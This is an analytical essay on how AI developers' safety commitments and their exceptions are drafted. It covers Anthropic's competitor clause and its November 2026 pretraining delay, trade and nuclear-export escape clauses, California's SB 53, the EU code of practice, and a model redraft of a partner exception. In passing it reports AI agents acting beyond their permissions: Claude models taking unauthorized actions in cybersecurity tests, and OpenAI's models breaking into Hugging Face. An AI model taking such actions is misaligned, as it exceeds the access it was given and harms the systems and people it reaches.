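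The table leaves out the case that seems most likely, in which Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless. Neither duty to delay applies in that case, because Anthropic isn't far enough ahead to have a leader's duty and lacks evidence that everyone else is careful. Its general safeguards and reporting rules still apply, and in the appendix the company says it "would strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances. Anthropic added a statement of this kind in April 2026, about five weeks after the rewrite.

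A leader's duty to pause also ends once the pause has used up its lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and pauses development to improve its safeguards. If its rivals continue at the same speed, they will catch up in four months, and the duty will end whether or not the safeguards are ready. In practice it would end earlier, because the duty applies only while the lead is significant.

The scenario in which competitors are careful is demanding in another way. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant rivals, and each is careful with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The duty applies only if all four are careful, which has a probability of

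0.8⁴ = 0.4096,

or about 41 percent. With eight such rivals it would be 17 percent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence, and a rival may be careful without being able to show it. If a careful rival can prove its care to Anthropic 70 percent of the time, the probability for each falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and for all four to about 10 percent.

The assumption that rivals act independently is probably too pessimistic. Developers copy each other's methods and face many of the same laws, so their behaviour tends to move together. If all four rivals were always careful or careless together, the probability that all were careful would be 80 percent. A law that required every developer to have the same safeguards and prove it to an inspector would raise this probability and the one that assumes independence, so it makes sense that Anthropic's policy combines conditional promises with lobbying for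 regulation. Until such a law exists, the duty is likely to be inactive much of the time.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has said that its safety depends on others. In its February 2025 framework, it also warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This caveat was much broader than OpenAI's clause because it had no specific trigger or minimum level of safeguards, and it did not require DeepMind to tell anyone if it decided to hold back from adopting the protocols.

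Meta's February 2025 framework built a comparison with other developers into its risk thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another developer's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would arguably stay below the threshold, so the rule would not apply and Meta would need no exception. Meta's April 2026 repeal weakened the commitment in a different way, since the new wording applies regardless of what competitors do.

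xAI's framework of August 2025 sets two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Neither number moves when a competitor releases something worse. But a limit that tolerates dishonesty in almost half of the test is very weak, and a developer could do far better under a conditional promise with a high starting point. A fixed duty gives outsiders something they can check. It does not by itself make them safe.

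### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who also defended the insider exclusion, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the false impression that it would have to stop unilaterally under certain conditions. He said the rewritten policy matched what Anthropic could sensibly do, and that the old one had never been as binding as its admirers believed.

One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way. The old text gives Karnofsky some support, because it included a footnote about careless rivals and allowed Anthropic to amend the policy. But this doesn't settle the complaint, because people who took a job at Anthropic or argued for light regulation based on what its staff told them are unlikely to have looked for a footnote.

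Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, criticized Anthropic more harshly. He argued that the company had broken important promises that others had relied on, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He gave the company credit for announcing the change before it needed to act on it.

Anthropic can answer the charge that it acted improperly by saying that it had always called the policy a living document and that it followed its own procedure for changing it. But withdrawing a promise to delay still gives other developers less reason to rely on its next one, and by the same reasoning makes its rivals' promises less credible. This matters because Appendix A requires strong evidence that competitors can contain the risk, and much of that evidence will consist of what competitors promise and publish.

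Williams and Freund, at the research organization GovAI, reacted negatively at first, mainly because they worried that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They later qualified this view, and they stress that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The new Risk Reports also give outsiders an overall assessment of risk, which the older reports on individual models did not.

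They count a commitment to match competitors' better safeguards among the gains. Under the current text, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" and can continue developing in the meantime, so the gain is smaller than it sounds. Their original worry also remains reasonable, because a promise to keep present safeguards addresses present dangers, while the commitment to pause was meant for models whose dangers the company did not yet know how to handle.

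Anthropic's best answer to all three criticisms is that the old promise would have failed anyway. A company that believed a pause would make the world more dangerous would have been tempted to decide that its models had not crossed the threshold, or to define the safeguards loosely. This is plausible, and the change to the insider exclusion shows how a company may adjust a requirement just before it has to meet it. But a company that weakens a strict rule must publish the change, which lets critics compare the two versions, while the new policy allows Anthropic to decide not to delay without revising the text.

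### A threshold crossed by expectation

The rewritten policy was first seriously tested in November 2026. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

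Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic found this threshold difficult to define and revised it twice between April and July. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays the same.

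In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by mid-July. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

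Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus showed its view of the threshold changing. In an early November version, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to develop and its overall rate of progress. Yet the day before, in the safety documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but that it was uncertain.

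Anthropic did declare that month that an RSP threshold had been crossed, but not by any model it had released. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Counting expectations makes sense because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check forecasts they have not seen, and Anthropic had redacted some of its forecasts from what METR could publish. It also did not specify which future models it had in mind.

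Under the new policy, this determination did not clearly oblige Anthropic to delay. The company plans to log and monitor all critical AI development, fund ambitious security research and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. Appendix A would require a delay if a highly capable model were imminent and Anthropic had clear evidence either that no competitor would soon have one or that every competitor about to have one was careful. Either would be hard to show with several developers so close together. On 10 November, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

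### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. The headline *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) suggests that the product itself will be that late. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant paragraph of Amodei's essay, which is more specific than either title. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No run was under way at the time.

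Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives the fullest account of what the decision covered:

| Activity at Anthropic | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model | Postponed by at least six weeks, and longer if safety and security progress falls short |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused until the filters against misuse improved |
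| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited until further testing |
| Using a new frontier model for research on its successors | Barred for the first 14 days after training |
| Smaller-scale research and development | Continued |
| Claude models already on sale | Unaffected |

None of this bound any other company. Anthropic also moved more than a hundred technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards from teams that make its models more capable. It had already moved dozens earlier in the year.

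The November decision was separate from a pause that summer, which was a response to incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, refers to two incidents and a pause in training unreleased models. Amodei wrote that the November delay did not follow any incident or credible concern about one, and that Anthropic made the decision to meet a "higher standard of safety".

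### How much the delay counts for

The delay is evidence that a company may still wait when a competitor clause frees it from a duty to do so. Anthropic's rivals had not agreed to do the same, and Appendix A did not clearly require it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's filing that it would not slow down on its own. He was at least partly wrong. Anthropic had also committed unilaterally to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

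How much the delay hurt Anthropic's competitive position is harder to determine. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also acknowledged that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose by 15.9 percent that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but they probably would not have risen so much if investors had expected Anthropic to lose its place in the market.

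The 14-day wait is weaker by Amodei's own standard, because he proposed that the law require more than 60 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he could hardly respond to it. He compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it ought to stop.

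Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would pass between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point of greatest danger. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 if each lasted 60 days. Even 84 days overstates the slowdown, because the previous model can continue the research while the new one waits. Still, Anthropic's staff would have two weeks to study each model before it began to shape the next. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a "first small step".

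Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He relies on a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a safer practice is possible and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the essay a step in the right direction but objects to the whole approach. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

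If he is right, a unilateral delay may do more good than the collective-action argument in Anthropic's policy implies, because it can change what competitors do. That would also weaken the case for waiting for them to act first. It is too early to know whether anyone will follow. OpenAI was moving in a similar direction before the announcement. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer adopt common limits on how capable its models may become, and promise not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

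Pachocki's main measure was pretraining loss, which shows how well a newly trained model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own figures and discussed the measure's drawbacks. A limit on pretraining loss depends on the developer's own model, so a careless rival would not loosen it. However, the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit while using that stage to make its models much more capable.

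## How to draft exceptions that leave the commitment in force

The party bound by a commitment usually loses very little by using an exception. Japan's government lost nothing when an American ship docked with undeclared weapons, and a developer that lets a favoured customer past its filters normally gains revenue. Nearly all trade agreements also let a government suspend its promises for a while. Political scientists have argued that this can make an agreement last longer, but only if the government has to give something up in return.

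### Why using an exception should cost something

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, define an escape clause as a provision that lets a country suspend a concession without violating or ending the agreement. In their model, two countries have promised each other low tariffs. In any single year, each would do best by raising its own tariff while the other kept its promise, but both are better off if both keep it. The argument has four steps:

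1. Each year brings a shock that neither government can predict, such as a surge of imports, and firms press for protection. Call the gain from breaking the promise that year *B*.
2. Without an escape clause, a single breach ends cooperation for good. This threat works in ordinary years, but a large enough shock makes *B* greater than everything the government expects from future cooperation, and the agreement collapses.
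3. With an escape clause, a government can raise its tariff for a year, pay a penalty *k* and then return to the agreement. It keeps its promise when *B* is smaller than *k* and uses the clause when *B* is larger.
4. The penalty has an upper limit, *K*. If *k* is higher than that, a government under severe pressure would rather leave.

The limit *K* is the value of the future cooperation that a government would lose by leaving. Let *V* be the average yearly value of the agreement with its escape clause, *N* the yearly value of having no cooperation, and *δ* the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one. Then

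*K* = *δ*(*V* − *N*) / (1 − *δ*).

If cooperation is worth one unit a year, the government will accept a loss of up to 9 units to stay in the agreement when *δ* is 0.9, but only 1 unit when *δ* is 0.5. A party that cares mostly about the present therefore needs an exit with a small penalty, but it will also use that exit often.

Trade law gives governments several ways to escape their commitments, some easier than others. A government that uses the main safeguard clause must compensate the exporting country or face equivalent retaliation. Antidumping duties, which a government may impose on imports sold at less than fair value, require no compensation. The United States had 92 safeguard cases between 1975 and 1990, or about 6 a year, while firms there filed 77 antidumping petitions between 1994 and 1999, or about 13 a year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it fits the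 prediction that governments and firms choose the easier route. A company also leaves itself an easier route if it writes a demanding partner exception but keeps the right to rewrite the whole policy overnight.

The model does not transfer directly to a unilateral commitment. In a trade agreement, each side tolerates the other's use of the escape clause because it may need the clause itself one day, and the injured side can collect the penalty. A company that makes a commitment alone owes nobody a penalty. Even if it agreed on one with its partner, the penalty could be far too low, because the people endangered by a weakened safeguard would not be parties to the agreement. The drafter has to discourage use of the exception in some other way, for example by requiring delay, publicity or someone else's approval.

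### Full compliance with a promise that asks for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) wrote *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* in response to researchers who had found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody punishes breaches. They compare this finding to a mistake a school board member might make. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not. She hears few wrong notes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

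States avoid agreements they expect to break, so most treaties require little beyond what the parties would have done anyway. The parties then have little reason to cheat, and compliance is high without enforcement. Such treaties have little of what Downs and colleagues call "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

In their model, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as a treaty becomes deeper. If two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, each needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

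Some of the evidence comes from arms control. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic arsenals are counterexamples, because they were deep and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is hard to know what would have happened without these treaties. This is fair, but the same difficulty affects every estimate of depth, including those that support their theory.

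A perfect compliance record is weak evidence of how much risk a commitment removes, and a commitment with an exception can be better than one without. Suppose one lab promises to cut a certain risk by 50 percent but exempts partners who account for 30 percent of it, while another promises to cut the same risk by 20 percent with no exceptions. If both keep their promises and no business moves to the exempt partners, both can report full compliance, but the first lab removes 35 percent of the risk (0.5 × 0.7) and the second removes 20 percent.

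### Lists and conditions

The simplest way to keep an exception small is to use a closed list, so that anything not on the list stays forbidden. The clause might read, "The company may give the organizations in Annex A access without filter B, for purpose C, and may make no other change for them."

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps a list of dual-use items, and in 2004 it adopted a "catch-all" rule for unlisted items that might end up in a weapons programme. Leaving an item off a closed list is dangerous if the list sets out what is forbidden, but errs towards caution if it sets out what is permitted. A drafter should therefore word the prohibition broadly and the exception narrowly. Company policies often do the reverse, with a precise prohibition and a broad exception for "trusted partners".

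The Australia Group, an informal group of 42 states and the European Union, coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) contain a looser exception, which allows faster licensing for destinations with "consistently excellent non proliferation credentials". Each government decides which destinations qualify. A named list would be easier for outsiders to check, though it too can grow, as Meta's list of military users did. Adding a name should require the same procedure as writing the exception.

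A permission can also depend on a continuing duty. Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty pairs its permission with a duty to discourage use of the weapon, but a party that neglects the duty does not clearly lose the permission. An exception can make that loss clear with the words "only while", as in "The partner may use the unfiltered model only while it keeps complete logs and gives the company access to them."

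The nuclear suppliers set up a similar procedure in 2005 for suspending transfers to countries that break their inspection agreements, although each government still decides for itself whether to suspend. Their India waiver also came with duties to report and consult. The group describes its own practice in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated in May. According to that account, members have met both duties at every regular meeting since 2008. This suggests that a reporting duty can last if it has a fixed place on a regular agenda, but it does not show that any report changed a decision.

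Conditions on an exception fail when the lab is reluctant to enforce them. A lab that earns a lot from a partner may overlook a month of missing logs, so the clause should end access automatically when a condition is breached, and restore it only if the lab decides to.

### Flow-down clauses

A partner that receives something dangerous can pass it on. A flow-down clause requires the partner to follow the supplier's restriction and to impose it on anyone further down the chain.

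Under the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, a government that imports certain sensitive items, such as enrichment equipment or material usable in weapons, must promise not to pass them to a third country without the exporting government's consent. The third country must then give the same assurances as the original importer. The guidelines are not legally binding, but many governments write these conditions into their nuclear supply agreements, which gives the exporter a right of consent it can rely on years later.

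The Australia Group's guidelines give governments more choice. Before allowing an export, a government should satisfy itself either that the buyer will not re-export the goods or that the buyer's own government would control any re-export under the same guidelines. If it can't confirm either, it should obtain assurances that the buyer will ask for its consent before re-exporting. Relying on the other government's controls is attractive for close partners because it avoids a consent request for every re-export, but it only works if those controls are as strict as they look.

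Copies are a particular problem for AI, because a partner with access to a model can make something like a copy by training its own model on the answers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* extend the consent rule to "any replica thereof", so a buyer cannot escape it by copying the machine it bought. A flow-down clause for AI might similarly read: "The partner may not give access to the model, or to any model trained on its outputs, to anyone who has not accepted these terms in writing."

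Flow-down clauses become less reliable with each transfer. If each company in a chain has a 90 percent chance of passing the terms on properly, the chance that they survive three transfers is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. The original supplier may not know who the third company is. It can usually punish a breach only by cutting off future supply, which matters little to a company that already has the weights. Flow-down clauses therefore suit access through the developer's own servers much better than transfers of weights.

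### Consulting the supplier who refused

A buyer turned away by one supplier can try another. Under the Australia Group's "no undercut" policy, a member that refuses an export licence tells the others. Another member may then approve an "essentially identical" sale only after consulting the member that refused. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had a similar rule for dual-use goods since 1992.

The definition of "essentially identical" determines how much the rule covers. In the Australia Group, it means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same recipient. A buyer may therefore avoid the rule by setting up a new front company. The rule also does not cover refusals of unlisted goods under catch-all provisions, and it stops applying once the original refusal expires or the member that issued it rescinds it.

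Even when the rule applies, the second government only has to consult before it approves the sale. This makes undercutting slower and more embarrassing, which is a cost in Rosendorff and Milner's sense, though probably a small one. The rule does not cover suppliers outside the Australia Group, such as Russia.

Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, finds that the group has gone ten years without a major reform but has agreed on changes to its control lists more consistently than the other export-control groups. It decides by consensus, and its members are unusually like-minded. AI developers are probably less like-minded, because they compete for the same customers.

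Still, the no-undercut rule would be a useful addition to AI policies because it makes a developer hear from a more cautious rival, whereas a competitor clause ties its safeguards to those of its most careless one. The rule could read: "Before giving an organization unfiltered access that another developer has refused it, the company will ask that developer for its reasons and record why it disagrees." Competition law could be an obstacle, since rivals who exchange information about customers may look as if they are organizing a boycott. The developers might need a government body or an independent organization to relay the refusals, and would have to limit them to those made for safety reasons.

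### Caps and end dates

A cap limits how much an exception can let through. For example, a commitment might say that "no more than 200 people may have unfiltered access at any time." A cap is easy to check and stops a small exception from gradually becoming normal practice. A fixed number works better than a share of a growing total, as the American cap on chip sales to China shows.

It is hard to choose what a cap should count. Two hundred careful researchers may pose less risk than one careless one, and for the most dangerous biology a single malicious user might be enough to cause serious harm. Caps are more useful when harm increases steadily with volume, as with chips or munitions.

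An end date makes the bound party decide again: "This permission ends after six months unless the approving panel renews it on new evidence." American trade law likewise limits protection under the safeguard clause to eight years, including any extension. Rosendorff and Milner suspect that expiry dates and planned renegotiation burden governments more than ordinary escape clauses do, which would explain why governments use them less. For a safety exception, some of that burden is desirable because it falls on the party that wants to keep the exception.

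Renewal easily becomes routine, particularly if the people who approved the exception also renew it and a large customer is waiting. The exception should therefore end unless the panel renews it. Requiring new evidence for renewal also helps, because the panel then has to look at what the partner did with its access during the previous six months.

### Reasons in public, and a decision by someone else

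Public notice creates a penalty for using an exception, which a unilateral commitment otherwise lacks. In the trade model, an international institution mainly confirms that a country has paid the penalty and tells other countries. Journalists, employees and rival companies can do some of this checking and reporting for an AI policy if the company publishes when it used an exception, for whom and why. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge a change under its competitor clause is a simple example.

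A notice is most useful before the exception takes effect, when critics can still change the decision. It should also be specific enough for outsiders to check. They could check "we removed the biology filter for 40 users at three vaccine institutes," but "we expanded access to support important research" is too vague to contradict. Some partners, such as intelligence agencies, will insist on secrecy. In those cases, the company can publish the number of exempt users and give the names to an outside auditor, though the public has to trust the auditor.

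It is harder to have exceptions approved by someone who does not gain from them. American safeguard law separates the factual question from the political one. The US International Trade Commission investigates whether imports have seriously injured an industry, and the president may grant protection only if it finds that they have. In the 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, 13 industries obtained protection and 7 more received other help. In CoCom, governments that wanted exceptions for their own firms judged one another's requests and refused very few. The two systems handled different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

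Anthropic's policy requires its board and trust to approve some decisions based on marginal risk, but directors still have duties to a company that benefits from going ahead. An outside panel has less to gain, but it depends on the company for information and often for its fees. A reasonable compromise is to let the company propose an exception and require an outside panel to confirm the facts behind the exception, such as whether the partner's security works as described.

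### A floor that overrides the exception

A floor is a minimum that applies whatever else the exception permits. The word "notwithstanding" can support a floor or an exception, depending on which clause it introduces. In Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty, it introduces the permission and so favours the exception. In the nuclear suppliers' Non-Proliferation Principle of 1994, it introduces the restriction. Notwithstanding the other provisions of the guidelines, a government may authorize a transfer only if it is satisfied that the transfer will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

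The India waiver kept this floor, because it permits transfers only if they satisfy all the other guidelines. The floor did not stop the waiver from undoing much of the group's rule on full inspections, because the exporting government judges whether the floor is met. A floor works better when it describes something observable: "Notwithstanding any exception in this policy, the company will not give model weights to a partner."

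A narrow exception can also be more durable than a broad one if it keeps a clear minimum requirement in force. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines (2008) allow some exports for the safe operation of existing facilities in countries without full inspections, but inspectors must still have access to those facilities. Suppliers should also tell one another when they intend to approve or refuse such an export, which gives other governments a chance to object.

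### What California enforces

All of these designs depend on someone enforcing the commitment as written, which California's attorney general can now do under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside evaluators.

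A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It has 30 days to publish and justify a material change and need not give notice beforehand, so it could widen an exception and start using it before the public learns of the change. The act does not restrict what the new text may contain. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill did not prescribe particular standards for the plans. At that point the bill still proposed annual audits, which the final act does not contain.

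The act itself does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The contract provision is an interoperability exception, and the developer that benefits from it can help write the terms that trigger it. The word "strictly" narrows the exception, because a company that can obey both the contract and the act must do so. But the act does not require a company to give public notice when it relies on the exception, and the exception has no end date.

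Two other provisions are drafted more carefully. A developer may report serious incidents under a federal rule instead of California's, but only if the state has found the federal rule at least substantially equivalent. Breaking the federal rule then counts as breaking the state act, and the state must withdraw its approval if the rules stop being equivalent. These conditions let the state and federal systems work together without lowering the standard much.

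The other provision in SB 53, on marginal risk, excludes risk from information that is already publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore discount the risk from information found in a textbook, but not from information available only through a rival's chatbot. At least for dangerous information, this rules out the comparison with rivals that competitor clauses rely on.

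### Does SB 53 deter breaches?

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version set the maximum at $10 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than a day. Suppose that a missing safeguard would delay its new model by two weeks, and that the model would bring in a tenth of its revenue. Waiting would cost it

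0.1 × $500 million × 14/365 ≈ $1.9 million,

which is nearly twice the maximum fine for one violation. If it expected to lose in court only one time in five, the expected fine would be $200,000. A larger company has even less to fear from the fine.

The calculation leaves out some consequences of a breach. A company might commit several violations at once, since a materially misleading statement about its compliance is a separate offence. A lawsuit would also attract attention, and the act protects employees who report breaches. A company that wants to seem responsible may find these much worse than the fine.

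The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had said in the model's safety report that the safeguards were needed only in some cases of high cyber risk. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with a release.

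The accusation shows the main weakness of a law that enforces whatever a company has written. A lab that promises never to release a model without a certain safeguard is liable if it does so even once. If its framework adds "except where equivalent protections apply", it can argue that any release complied. If it promises only to "consider" the safeguard, it is almost impossible to catch breaking its promise. All else being equal, a lawyer who wants to reduce liability will recommend the second or third version.

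SB 53 limits this incentive somewhat, because companies must cover the required topics and publicly justify material changes. It was also meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own practices, lets the government check their claims, and uses the evidence to improve later policy. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But if a company's written commitments are permissive, checking its claims against them can show only that it met those weak commitments.

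The law also missed an important case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no disclosure rule applied. The act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or very large damage. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the proposal might also create an obstacle for OpenAI's competitors. That may be true, but a rule that applies to every large developer reduces the pressure for competitor clauses, whatever the proposer's motives.

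SB 53 probably deters companies that care about their reputation from openly breaking clear promises. It does little to deter broad exceptions, and may encourage them. A modest amendment could help by requiring companies to state who benefits from each exception in their frameworks, when it ends and who approves its use. Companies could still write broad exceptions, but they would have to describe them accurately.

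### Europe's "similarly safe" models

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a company that signs the safety chapter normally has to bring in independent outside evaluators for its most capable models. It may skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on the risk in question.

Under the code, the reference model must either have completed the full risk process with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code was published. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, which is presumed if the company built it. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and the company must not know of any difference between the two that would raise the risk.

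An exemption for models that hardly differ from the last one evaluated is much safer than a competitor clause, because the comparison is with a model whose risk the company has reason to think acceptable. A rival's reckless release cannot become the baseline just because it exists. The exemption also saves evaluators from repeating their work.

Its weakest part is the treatment of older models. A model that was already on sale when the code appeared can serve as a reference without having gone through the full process, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company makes that judgment itself, and the exemption removes the outsiders who might have disagreed with it. An expiry date for old reference models would reduce the problem.

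### A partner exception, redrafted

Imagine a lab called Larkfield whose framework contains this rule: "We will not provide our most capable model without the filter that blocks dangerous biology." Vaccine researchers complain that the filter refuses legitimate questions, so Larkfield adds an exception:

"Larkfield may provide trusted partners with access on modified terms where appropriate to support legitimate research, security or commercial needs."

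The six questions show how little of the rule remains:

| Question | Answer under the weak exception |
|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Any "trusted partner", a term Larkfield does not define |
| Which acts does it allow? | Any "modified terms", perhaps even a copy of the weights |
| What triggers it? | A research, security or commercial need, which covers almost every customer |
| Who decides? | Someone at Larkfield, possibly in sales |
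| How long does it last? | Indefinitely |
| Who learns of its use? | Nobody outside Larkfield and the partner |

A stronger version could read as follows:

1. **Partners and acts.** "Larkfield may switch off the biology filter for the research institutes named in Annex A, for work on vaccines and diagnostic tests. It may change no other safeguard." This replaces "trusted partners" and "modified terms" with closed lists.
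2. **Condition.** "Access continues only while the institute verifies each user, keeps complete logs and reports suspected misuse within 24 hours. If it stops doing any of these, access ends automatically." Larkfield no longer has to find the courage to cut off a customer.
3. **Flow-down.** "The institute may not share access, or any model trained on the outputs, without Larkfield's written consent. Anyone who receives either must accept these terms." This covers outside collaborators, who often work on the same projects.
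4. **No undercut.** "If another developer has refused the institute similar access on safety grounds, Larkfield will ask for its reasons before deciding." The question goes through an independent body, for the sake of competition law.
5. **Cap.** "No more than 200 people in total may have unfiltered access at any time." Larkfield cannot turn the exception into a product line without changing the policy.
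6. **Approval.** "A panel of three outside experts, none with a financial interest in Larkfield or the institute, must approve each institute after checking its security." The sales team can propose an institute but cannot admit it.
7. **Expiry.** "Each approval ends after six months. The panel may renew it only after reviewing a sample of the logs." The sample gives the panel new evidence.
8. **Notice.** "At least seven days before access begins, Larkfield will publish the name of the institute, the number of users and its reasons." Other scientists can then warn Larkfield about a bad choice.
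9. **Floor.** "Notwithstanding clauses 1 to 8, a second filter will continue to block requests for help with making a biological weapon, and Larkfield will not give anyone the weights." No approval can remove these two protections.
10. **Changes.** "Larkfield will publish any widening of this exception, with reasons, 60 days before it takes effect." SB 53 would allow the company to publish afterwards.

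The rewritten exception still gives vaccine researchers what they asked for, but it creates several burdens for Larkfield, including the panel's reviews. If ten institutes take part and each needs two reviews a year, at 30 hours per review, the panel's work takes 600 hours, or about a third of a full-time employee's year. This is a minor expense for a company that can train such a model.

Lost sales may matter much more. Suppose the old exception would have served 40 partners paying $500,000 a year each, and only ten qualify under the new one. Larkfield could lose up to $15 million a year, though some of the other 30 would buy the filtered model instead. A rival with a looser policy might also win over an institute that doesn't want to wait for the panel.

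Delay is a more serious problem in an emergency. If a new disease broke out, a hospital laboratory not in Annex A might need unfiltered access within hours. Larkfield could let the panel's chair approve access for 14 days and publish the notice afterwards. This would be reasonable if the floor still applied and the chair could not renew the permission alone. Without those limits, customers would soon claim that many ordinary needs were emergencies.

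The second filter will also hinder research by sometimes blocking legitimate questions, because defending against a pathogen requires some of the same knowledge as misusing it. Larkfield could offer human review of blocked requests, but some researchers would still not get an answer.

The stronger exception also increases Larkfield's legal risk. Under SB 53, the attorney general could sue if the company admitted a 201st user or published a notice two days late, while the old wording was so loose that Larkfield could hardly have broken it. If ten clauses are too many, the company could drop the no-undercut rule first, since consultation adds little when an independent panel already examines each institute. It could also raise the cap if the panel's log reviews showed no misuse. It should keep the outside approval and the floor, because without them it could grant itself nearly everything the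 old exception allowed.
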